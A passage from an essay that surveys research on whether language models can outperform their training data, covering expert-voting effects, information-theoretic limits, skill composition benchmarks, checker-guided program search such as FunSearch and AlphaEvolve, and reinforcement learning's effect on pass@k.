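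That explanation is reasonable, but it is based on only three models. The researchers could measure variety only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. All three models were also the same size, and none played much above 1,500, so they may have been too small to play better whatever they learned from. A simpler test avoids this doubt. Five simulated experts sorted items into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of a known rule. A model trained on their answers beat the best of them when their errors differed enough and the temperature was low.

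The chess result also requires the model to treat similar positions alike. After about move 15, nearly every position is new, so the model usually has no recorded moves to count and has to infer the most common choice from similar positions. The theory takes this ability for granted by assuming that every expert has an answer to every question.

Lower temperatures also improved the scores of ordinary language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages. This supports the idea that a low temperature removes errors. It isn't evidence of transcendence, because it compares each model with itself at higher temperatures, not with the people it learned from.

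### Experts who know different things

In the chess games, any player might face the same opening position. But people mostly write about what they know, so the condition that every expert is equally likely to answer doesn't hold.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 10 percent of the time in the other's, so each scores 50 percent on a test covering both fields equally. If each wrote half the answers in each field, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 would also score 50 percent. But if the lawyer wrote 90 percent of the answers about law and the cryptographer wrote 90 percent of those about cryptography, the share of right answers in each field would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The imitator would then score 82 percent, higher than either person, without lowering the temperature.

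Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, 2025) call this skill selection. They prove that, with two experts, it works only if the expert who is better on a question is, on the whole, also more likely to write about it. They distinguish it from skill denoising, their name for the voting effect, and from skill generalization, in which a model answers a question that none of its sources could answer.

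They tested all three by training language models on facts about invented people and places. They took the structure of a real database and had a language model replace the names, so that nothing the trained models had learned earlier would help. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, then wrote paragraphs of simple sentences about these people and places.

To test denoising, the researchers gave 100 experts a random 20 percent of the facts each, and false beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small older model, on what the experts wrote, and it completed more than 80 percent of the facts correctly. This worked because the experts made different errors. If the question is which country someone comes from, about 20 experts name the right one and the other 80 scatter their answers. With 40 wrong countries, each would get about two votes, far fewer than the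 right one. At temperature 1, however, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' own level.

To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert good knowledge of only 10 percent, or even 1 percent, of those areas. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate. Accuracy fell when the experts wrote more often about things they didn't know.

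Selection can explain why one chatbot can discuss both contract law and encryption better than almost any individual. But with selection alone, the chatbot's answer to any single question is no better than that of the specialist who supplied it.

Generalization comes closer to producing something new. Suppose one expert knows that an invented person was born in Torland, and another knows that the capital of Torland is Mirr. Neither can answer the question "What is the capital of the country where that person was born?", which Abreu and colleagues call a two-hop question because it takes two facts to answer. They trained a model with a billion parameters on the single facts and on 80,000 two-hop examples in which one expert knew both facts, to show it what such questions look like. Then they asked it two-hop questions that needed facts from two different experts.

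The model got 34 percent of these right. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the capital that appears most often, got 20 percent. The model knew nearly all the single facts, so its difficulty was in combining them. Rewriting the single facts in more varied wording raised the score only to 37 percent. The score rose to over 60 percent when the model could look up the country, write it down and then look up that country's capital, which turns the problem back into selection.

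No single source could have supplied these answers, but anyone who put two of the sources together could have worked them out. Longer and less obvious combinations are a separate matter. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery". By design, all their experts make random mistakes or write mostly about what they know. These experiments can't show whether real authors are similar enough for the results to apply to them.

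### Whether processing can add information

An argument from information theory seems to rule out any larger gain. Suppose *W* is something about the world, *X* is the text people wrote about it, and *Y* is whatever a computer makes out of that text. The data processing inequality states that

*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a witness noticed only that a car was red, no rewriting of the statement will reveal its number plate. Training and running a language model are ways of processing text. So, the argument goes, the output can't contain anything that people hadn't already put in.

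The argument that a model only needs to imitate the people who wrote its text also has a mathematical version. In this version, the best possible predictor of a text is the process that produced it, so perfect training would copy that process and add nothing.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't account for the work needed to extract information. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes, 89 and 97. It has no other prime factors, so the number determines them, and finding them adds no information in the theorem's sense. Yet most people who see the number don't know its factors.

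The rules of a programming problem often determine its best solutions. For example, the instructions allowed for sorting three numbers determine which routines are the shortest. If the inequality stopped a language model from finding one of these routines, it would also stop a person or an exhaustive search. The inequality does limit what a model can learn about facts that neither the text nor the rules determine, such as the genome of a future virus or the running time of a program on a new chip, which someone has to observe or measure.

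In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the apparent conflict to the assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess far better than people by playing against itself. The rules and the training method are short, but the trained program stores megabytes of learned information. Under classical information theory, almost none of those megabytes count as new information.

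They propose a measure for learners with a limit *T* on computing time. Consider every program that can predict the data *X* within that limit. Each has a length in bits, and the better its predictions are, the fewer extra bits it takes to record the data with its help. The best program, *P*\*, is the one with the smallest total:

*P*\* = the program *P* that minimises |*P*| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*(*X*)]

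Here |*P*| is the program's length, and the other term is the average number of extra bits. The length of *P*\* is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure the learner can extract from the data. The extra bits measure what still looks random to the learner.

A million coin flips have very low epiplexity, because a short program that gives heads and tails equal odds predicts them as well as any other program. A string that repeats 0101 forever also has low epiplexity, because a short program predicts it completely. Ordinary text and computer code have more, because a longer program can capture their patterns and save more bits than its extra length adds.

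By this measure, computation can create things to learn. Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells containing 0 or 1 that change in steps. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. Under one rule, the models soon learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from random data. Under rule 54, they kept improving throughout training. The three rules are about equally simple to write down, so the amount a learner can get from data may have little to do with the length of the program that generated the data.

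They then hid part of the input. A program picked a random row of 32 cells, ran rule 30 on it for four steps, and deleted the first few cells of the original row. The model saw what remained and had to predict the result. If three cells are missing, eight starting rows are possible. To predict well, the model has to use the part of the result it has already seen to work out which of the eight is correct. The program that made the data never had to do this, because it had the full row.

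The models learned to make nearly the best possible predictions, but each extra hidden cell roughly multiplied the computing power they needed. That fits a strategy of trying every possible row and discarding those that don't match, though the researchers infer this from the computing power needed and haven't traced it inside the models.

The other version could be solved with less computation. A program generated a Markov chain of 512 symbols, choosing each from eight possibilities with probabilities that depended only on the symbol before it. The program showed the model its table of probabilities with some entries missing. The model could look up the probabilities for symbols still in the table, but had to estimate the others from the sequence so far. For example, if A had followed C six times out of eight, A was a good guess after the next C. The models learned both methods, although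 the program that made the sequences contained only the lookup, and they became about as accurate as the theoretical best.

These experiments refute the argument that a perfect predictor can contain nothing its source lacked. Finzi and colleagues compare the situation to a detective story, an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to reason from the clues. The argument about Tycho Brahe's journal is similar, but these experiments show real models learning the extra skill.

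The order of the data can matter for the same reason. When the researchers put the final position of each chess game before its moves, the model had to work out how the players might have got there. By their measure, it learned more than a model that saw the moves first, and after further training it was better at judging who was winning. The games were the same, so in classical information theory both orderings contain the same amount of information.

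None of this shows that a model will learn the skill someone wants. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner picks up, whether or not that structure is useful for a given task. They also think, but haven't proved, that the size of the program that made the data sets no general limit on the size of the best predictor. Their tasks have known best solutions, so a model could at most match them.

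Another of their results shows that a good predictor may learn something quite different from the rule behind the data. With limited computing power, models trained on rule 54 seem to have learned a growing collection of typical patterns and what happens when they collide. A model that worked through the steps one at a time did better only above a certain level of computing power, probably because it had found the short rule itself.

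### Predicting orbits without learning Newton's law

Sceptics can point to an experiment in which a model predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly but apparently learned no physics it could use elsewhere. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter model on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had the same design as a language model but read the positions of planets instead of words. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

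The researchers then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between a planet and its sun as

*F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. They trained the model a little further to predict this force from examples. If it already used something like Newton's law, this should have been easy. Its predictions for our own solar system were poor.

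They also had it predict the strength of the force in many other simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none made physical sense. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true masses and positions, so the search method did not cause the failure.

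The pattern was similar for the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always suggested legal moves. When one of them had to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the legal moves on its wrong board were frequently the same as on the real one. It had apparently learned little more about the board than it needed to continue the list.

This weakens the argument from Brahe's journal, because a model can predict correctly using a collection of shortcuts. Similarly, a model that only imitates code might write convincing programs for familiar problems using methods that fail on new ones. The analogy is limited because the orbit model was small and was trained only on positions.

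*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines the model that Vafa and colleagues had released and suggests that the failure had more specific causes. Vafa's team had turned positions into word-like symbols by cutting each axis into 7,000 sections and giving each section its own symbol. The symbols didn't show which sections were next to each other, so the model had to learn this in training. It did so only roughly, and its internal representation of a circular orbit looked like a blurred cloud. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have found a law that depends on distance.

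Liu and colleagues trained new models on plain coordinates and added small random errors to the inputs so that the models would learn to recover from their own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions a model could see. With 100 positions, a model represented the shape of the orbit almost perfectly and the force less well. The astronomer Johannes Kepler also described orbits by their shape, as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them. With only two positions, a model represented the force better than the shape.

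The reason is in the equations. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is roughly

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*<sup>2</sup>,

where *a* is the acceleration that gravity causes. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A model that sees only the last two positions can't fit an ellipse through a long stretch of orbit, so it has to work out the acceleration.

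The same kind of model can learn something like Newton's law from positions alone, but only after the researchers remove the easier option. Models with long histories predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accurate prediction did not favor Newton's approach. The fix also relies on giving every simulated sun the same mass, which is a simplification. The masses varied in Vafa's simulations, and two positions of one planet are not enough to determine an unknown sun's mass.

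The two groups also used different tests. Liu and colleagues checked whether they could read the force from the model's internal numbers. Vafa and colleagues argue that this kind of check can't show which internal quantities a model uses, so they tested how their model handled new tasks. The follow-up therefore shows that the model contains information about the force, but not that it could apply that information to another problem.

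Liu and colleagues also point out that a researcher has to know what to look for inside a model. They could search for Newton's force because Newton had already described it. If a model had learned a law that no person knew, this method would not reveal it, and the model would have no way to write it down.

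## Whether combining known parts can yield new solutions

Some people accept that a model can outperform the work it was trained on but say that everything it writes only recombines existing work. To test this claim, we need to know what kinds of new solutions recombination could not produce.

### Three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring what a fixed set of rules allows, and changing those rules. Ordinary programming has examples of each.

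A cache is a small store of recently used items. When it is full, the program must discard the item that has gone unused for longest. A hash table finds any item almost immediately but doesn't record the order of use. A linked list, a chain in which each item points to its neighbours, records the order but is slow to search. The standard solution combines them by having the table store each item's place in the chain, so the program can both find items and update their order quickly.

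Liu's neural network, which looked for better Shellsort gaps, was exploring. It kept the sorting method and varied the numbers.

Changing the rules is less common. A list of *n* items has *n*! possible orderings, and comparing two items has only two outcomes, so any method that sorts by comparing needs at least log<sub>2</sub>(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case. For a million items, that is about 18.5 million. But a program can sort a million exam marks from 0 to 100 without comparing them. It can keep 101 counters, add one to the right counter for each mark, and then write out each mark as many times as it occurred.

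The counting method is also a combination in one sense, since counters and loops are both old, but it breaks a rule that every comparison method follows. The charge of "only recombination" is then that a model can join and adjust known techniques but can't give up a rule they all share.

Even if this were true, it wouldn't establish the ceiling claim. The combined cache is better than either of its parts, and the best recorded solution to another problem might also be worse than a combination nobody has tried.

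### Recombination in patents

Human inventors rely heavily on combinations too. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues measured this in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), using US patents from 1790 to 2010. The patent office gives each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. Its roughly 161,000 codes are very specific. One covers measuring or testing with superconductors that work above 30 kelvin (−243 °C). When the office adds a code, it also applies it to earlier patents, so the codes are consistent over the whole period.

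A patent adds a new combination if no earlier patent has the same set of codes. About 60 percent of patents did so, and this rate barely changed in nearly two centuries, while 77 percent of all patents combined at least two codes. New codes have appeared much more slowly since about 1870. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors now work almost entirely by combining existing technologies.

The method probably overstates the share of inventions that are combinations, because examiners can describe an invention only in codes. A technology that the office hasn't recognised yet has no code, which could make recent inventions look less original than they are. The codes also don't show how good an invention is. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that a recombination can't be a real invention. The patent for recombinant DNA, a major invention, combined 24 codes, 20 of them from the same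 broad class.

Goedecke argues in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* that people in general have ideas by combining known parts, which is close to Csaszar's reply to Felin. He is puzzled that models know about far more fields than any person but, when he wrote, had not produced any notable new ideas. Models have since begun to do new mathematical work, but he was right to find their earlier lack of new ideas odd. One explanation is that knowing the parts is much easier than choosing which to combine.

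### How many combinations there are

The number of ways to choose *k* techniques from *n* is

*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!).

A programmer who knows 1,000 techniques can make 499,500 pairs, about 166 million sets of three and 41 billion sets of four. For sets of five, the number is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 8,250,291,250,200.

A computer that tested a million of these sets of five techniques every second would need about 95 days to test them all. For sets of ten, it would need more than 8 billion years. Both figures count only one way to join each set, but five techniques can be put in 120 orders.

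Inventors have tried only a tiny share of the possible combinations of known parts, and they don't choose at random. About 40 percent of patents reuse an earlier combination. Youn and colleagues roughly estimate that random choice would produce a repeat about one time in 10,000. They point out that many combinations would be useless, such as a toothbrush that makes espresso.

The objection that the hard step is choosing what to combine is correct, but it applies to people and machines alike. Goedecke uses it against systems that attach a model to a checker. If someone connected a random number generator to a program that tests for primes, he says, it would be unfair to credit the generator with inventing new primes. But random guessing works well there because about one in 22 ten-digit numbers is prime. If only one set of five techniques in a trillion solved a problem, a system that found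 it within a few thousand attempts would have to be choosing well, through something like intuition or by learning from its failures.

### Combinations too rare to have been in the training text

A model that could only repeat combinations from its training text would fail when asked for one that the text didn't contain. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) based their *Skill-Mix* test on this. They listed 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. A program picked *k* skills and one topic at random, and the model had to show all the skills in a passage of at most *k* − 1 sentences on that topic.

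In one case, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a piece of everyday physics and a statistical syllogism (most members of a group have some quality, so this member probably does too). It wrote a duellist's boast that his victory was as certain as an object's fall, and that only uneven ground could make him lose. The passage was one sentence too long, and GPT-4 shortened it when asked to check it. When the researchers tried the four-skill version themselves, they took an average of more than seven minutes per question.

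GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, earned full marks on 94 percent of two-skill combinations, 52 percent of four-skill combinations and 29 percent of six-skill combinations, counting the best of three attempts. Most other models could hardly combine three skills.

Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of these combinations the training text could have contained. They left out the 17 most common skills. Of the rest, an average skill appeared in at most 1.44 percent of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22 percent, and they put the total at no more than 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of sentences with a given topic and five given skills is at most

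0.0144<sup>5</sup> × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07.

At most about 7 percent of the combinations should therefore have appeared at all. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12 percent of them, under stricter marking that gave no credit for a skill if the passage named it. Even if it had copied all 7 percent, the other 5 percent would have been new. For combinations of six skills, the estimate is 0.1 percent, and GPT-4 earned full marks on 8 percent.

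The estimate has two weaknesses. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training text, so the researchers used a public collection instead. They also tested only pairs of skills for independence, but a persuasive speech, for example, probably uses many skills at once. For five skills, this could plausibly close the gap. For six, the estimate would have to be about 80 times too low to close it, so the conclusion that GPT-4 combined skills in new ways is fairly safe.

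Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tested whether smaller models could learn to combine skills. They trained two models on about 14,000 passages by GPT-4 that each showed one, two or three skills. The passages combined only literary and rhetorical skills. The researchers then asked the models to combine other kinds of skill, such as logic and common sense, which the training passages had shown only one at a time. For combinations of three of these skills, the success rate of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat rose from 4 to 37 percent after training, and that of Mistral-7B from 8 to 49 percent. For combinations of five, LLaMA's success rate after training was still only 2 percent.

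Training LLaMA only on passages that each used one skill raised its score on single skills from 46 to 87 percent, but its score on combinations of three rose only from 4 to 5 percent. Adding passages with two skills raised the score for three to 25 percent. The model seems to have learned something general about combining skills, which it could apply to skills it had never seen combined.

These models are several generations old. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Every leading commercial model still did 4 to 10 percent worse on a skill when the task also required other skills, with the largest drop in planning. But the largest models lost only a few points as tasks mixed more skills, whereas GPT-4's score on Skill-Mix fell by more than half between two skills and five. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but combining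 skills no longer seems to be a major obstacle for the strongest models.

### Learning the parts without learning to combine them

Other experiments support Zhao and colleagues' finding that practice on separate skills isn't enough. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to carry out operations on data structures. For example, inserting 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 4, 3], since programmers count positions from 0. A longer task might then require deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

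Models that practised single operations got better at them but improved little on sequences, whereas models that practised sequences usually improved at both. One reason is that an early mistake spoils every later step. Models also had trouble switching between inserting and deleting. The gap between the two kinds of training was largest on tasks that required working out several branches separately and then merging the results. Models that practised only single steps could do them almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the whole task fell to nearly zero as the problems got longer.

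In an extreme case described in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model pretrained only on two separate operations failed every question that needed both, and reinforcement learning didn't help. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* that including examples of the simple tasks in the prompt could make open models worse at the combined task, because the models struggled to recognise and combine the skills it needed.

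Models can improve sharply after very little exposure to combined skills, according to *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026). In *Composition-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning on two-part problems raised the smallest model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 percent. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on puzzles that involve reaching a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. The models could then build kinds of expression they hadn't practised, though some lopsided ones remained difficult.

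Models therefore learn to combine techniques partly from seeing examples. Human text is full of them, since most programs combine several techniques, so a large model has far more to learn from than the small models in these experiments. It is harder to say how far the ability extends beyond combinations like the ones a model learned from.

### Larger versions of familiar problems

The best-known evidence of failure is *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues. As Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reports, they found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59 percent of the time and two four-digit numbers 4 percent of the time. They also gave it logic puzzles about who lives in which house and owns which pet. It solved all the puzzles with two houses, 10 percent of those with four, and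 none with five.

Dziri's team then trained GPT-3, an older model, on 1.8 million multiplications, including three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit ones. It did very well on new problems of the same sizes, but got only 2 percent of four-digit by three-digit problems right. Someone who had learned the method would find these only slightly harder, so the team concluded that the model was matching patterns.

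That was a reasonable conclusion about GPT-3, but not about language models in general. Quanta Magazine also describes a model trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits. It could add 100-digit numbers with only about 3 percent accuracy, but this rose to 98 percent when researchers added information about each digit's position. The model had failed because of how it received the numbers, much as the orbit model had trouble because its symbols hid distances.

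Language models also have mathematical limits. Binghui Peng and colleagues proved that a transformer, the type of network behind most of these models, can't solve certain problems with many dependent steps when they are too large for it. Writing out intermediate steps helps, as it did with Chollet's sum, but there will always be a larger problem that a given system can't solve. This is also true of people, and the proofs don't show that the limit is at or near the best recorded human solution.

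### Tests of exploring, combining and changing the method

Failing on a larger puzzle is different from failing to find a new approach, and *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests for the two separately with mathematics problems, using a scheme based on Boden's. A program generates the problems, so the researchers can control exactly what a model practises beforehand.

In the test of exploring, the model practises counting rectangles inside an octagon and then has to count them inside a 12-sided shape. In the test of combining, it practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, finding the roots of polynomials. It then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

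In the remaining test, the problem looks familiar but the practised method no longer works well. For example, a model might practise counting the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. It can do this case by case, adding the 40 words with three c's, the 60 with two and the 30 with one to get 130. The test problem is to count the words of length *n* that can be made from three letters when each letter is available *n* − 1 times, which would take far more cases. It is quicker to count all 3<sup>*n*</sup> strings and subtract the three that repeat a single letter. For *n* = 5, this gives 243 − 3 = 240.

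They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 practice problems for each test. A programming follow-up, *RL Grokking Recipe* by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to write programs that simulate balls bouncing in a container. The model practised complications such as gravity or a moving container one at a time, then had to handle two at once.

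| Test | Mathematics (*OMEGA*) | Programming (*RL Grokking Recipe*) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring: harder problems of the same type | Up 53 points on logic puzzles, but only 8 on geometry | 50–75% one level up, 15–50% two levels up, below 10% three levels up |
| Combining two practised skills | Little or no gain in most cases, 15 points at best | 60–70%, up from almost zero |
| Changing the method | Near zero in most cases | Near zero |

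Combining worked much better in programming than in mathematics. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that a programmer can often join two pieces of code largely as they are, whereas joining two mathematical methods may take a new step of reasoning. This is plausible, but the studies also used different models, which could explain part of the difference. If their explanation is right, models should do better on programming problems that require connecting known modules than on those that require merging two ideas into one.

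The near-zero scores for changing the method are weaker evidence than they seem that models only recombine known parts, because counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard textbook technique. A model that fails to use it may know it but not think of it. Even a model that used it successfully would not have found anything new to people.

The training may also have caused some of the failures. On one set of matrix problems, the model solved 70 percent of the unusual cases before practising the standard method and 40 percent afterwards. The narrow practice seems to have made it less flexible. It also isn't clear that the model needed a new idea for the programming test, because the unusual cases there include balls that bounce straight up and down forever, which an accurate simulator should handle like any others.

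Neither study tested the leading models of the time on changing methods. *OMEGA* tested four of them, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, but only on increasingly difficult problems, where their scores fell to almost zero. Some of these failures happened because the models gave up on the method. On the harder matrix problems it got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 spent a smaller share of its reasoning calculating and a larger share guessing than on easier ones, even though its calculations were more accurate.

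### Whether a new combination is better

None of these experiments tested whether a model's combination was better than what people already had. A Skill-Mix passage could earn full marks without being worth reading. A program had already worked out the answers to the mathematics and simulation problems, so a model could at best match them. Goedecke makes a similar complaint about a study in which models' ideas received higher novelty ratings than people's. He thinks the ideas were more random but not more promising.

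Joining a hash table to a linked list makes a better cache than either would alone, but joining a hash table to an ordinary sorting routine will often just make a program slower. If nobody had tried either combination, both would be new, and a programmer would have to test them against the best existing program to find out which was worth keeping. There are more than 8 trillion ways to choose five techniques from 1,000, so people can't have tried them all, but we can't infer from that number how many of the untried ones would beat the best known solution to any problem.

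## Reinforcement learning and search guided by a checker

A checker makes it practical to test thousands of new combinations, and it supplies facts that no training text contains, such as how long a newly written sorting routine takes on a particular chip. The data processing inequality doesn't limit what a system can learn from this measurement, because the information comes from running the routine on the chip.

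The measurements can guide a search, in which the system keeps the programs that score well and prompts the model to improve on them, without changing the model itself. They can also guide reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters.

### The evolutionary loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a search system called FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its successor. Both systems work in roughly this way:

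1. A person writes a starting program and a checker that gives any program a score. The person also marks which parts of the program may change. In AlphaEvolve, these parts can start as single lines that just return a constant.
2. The system picks some of the better programs from its store and puts them in a prompt. FunSearch normally used two at a time, and AlphaEvolve usually adds their scores.
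3. The language model proposes a new version. In AlphaEvolve, it usually names the lines to replace and writes the new ones.
4. The system runs the new program and scores it. AlphaEvolve can start with quick, easy tests and drop programs that do badly before running the expensive ones.
5. The new program goes into the store with its score, and the system returns to step 2.

FunSearch divides its stored programs into groups, called islands, that develop separately. If it always built on its single best program, it would soon fill its store with near copies. It periodically clears the islands with the weakest programs and restarts them with better programs from other islands. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested a version with only one island on a hard mathematical problem, it came close to the best possible answer but did not reach it in any of five runs.

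FunSearch rewrote a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals from a small model. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models, can change files hundreds of lines long, and needs only thousands of proposals. Having fewer proposals to test makes it practical to spend around 100 hours of computing time testing one program.

Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications, and report several records. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for such methods and improved it through 15 successive changes, rather than writing the methods directly. Some changes added random noise to make the search explore more widely. Others steered it towards whole numbers and halves, which are easier to turn into an exact method.

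### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The simplest way to use a checker is to try many times and keep anything that passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If each independent attempt has a probability *p* = 0.001 of success, a single attempt almost always fails. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 63 percent, with 1,000 attempts, and over 99 percent with 5,000.

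The same formula applies to whole runs of a search. FunSearch found its best answer to one problem in 4 of 140 runs. At that rate, someone repeating the experiment would need 24 runs for an even chance of finding it.

Attempts by one model are rarely independent, though. A model that misunderstands a problem may misunderstand it every time, and then extra attempts help much less than the formula suggests.

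Repetition alone also fails when a solution needs several improvements at once. Suppose a program needs ten successive improvements, and the model finds each one once in 100 tries. The chance of getting all ten in a single attempt is

(1/100)<sup>10</sup> = 1/10<sup>20</sup>.

If a solution needs ten independent improvements, each with a 1 in 100 chance per try, a system making a million attempts a second would take about three million years on average to get all ten in one attempt. But if a checker confirms each improvement and the system keeps it, each one takes about 100 tries, so all ten take about 1,000.

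This only works if the checker can score each partial improvement. If the score rises only when two improvements are both present, the system has to find five pairs. Each pair takes about 10,000 tries, for a total of 50,000. If the score doesn't rise until all ten are in place, the search needs about 10<sup>20</sup> tries again. (The example also assumes that later improvements are as easy to find as earlier ones, which is usually optimistic.)

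People can sometimes redesign a score to give more partial credit. The number of multiplications in a matrix method is a whole number, so most changes to the search program leave the best result unchanged. Novikov and colleagues therefore also measured how many random starting points led to the best result. A change that made more starting points reach that result then raised the score, even if it didn't improve the result itself.

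A checker also removes a limit on models that only imitate. Lowering the temperature makes a model's rare answers even rarer, and a faster routine may be one of them. With a checker, the model only has to produce that routine once, because the checker can identify it.

### What reinforcement learning does with a score

In reinforcement learning, the score changes the model. A common method called GRPO has the model answer the same problem several times and compares the results. Answer *i*, with score *r<sub>i</sub>*, gets the weight

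*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of all the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores).

Suppose one answer out of eight passes and scores 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the passing answer gets a weight of about 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Training then makes the passing answer more likely and the others less likely.

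If all eight answers fail, every score equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model's chance of success is 1 in 1,000, all eight fail more than 99 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran into a similar difficulty. They built 1,877 exercises in diagnosing why an AI model's training had failed. In a pilot, training on 1,200 example answers raised a model's score on the hard exercises to 0.785, whereas reinforcement learning without the examples moved it only from 0.311 to 0.314. The pilot used very little reinforcement learning, just 15 steps. In the full study, reinforcement learning after the examples added only modest gains. The model mostly repeated its remaining mistakes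 in every attempt, so comparing attempts probably taught it little.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Defenders of the ceiling claim can accept that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable but deny that it adds any ability the pretrained model lacked. The best-known evidence for this view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures before and after reinforcement learning. Most of the models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was LLaMA-3.1-8B.

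They gave each model up to 1,024 tries per problem to find out what it could solve at all. If *c* of a model's *n* answers are correct, the estimate for *k* tries is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* include a correct one.

The trained models did better with one try, but the base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. The table shows the percentage of difficult mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved as training progressed.

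| Training steps | Practice problems, 1 try | Practice problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

A model can improve greatly on single tries and still solve fewer problems overall. Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of two problems on a single try. With 256 tries at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises its chance to 90 percent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, its average success rate on a single try rises from 2 to 45 percent, but it can now solve only one of them.

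Yue and colleagues report that the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model hadn't.

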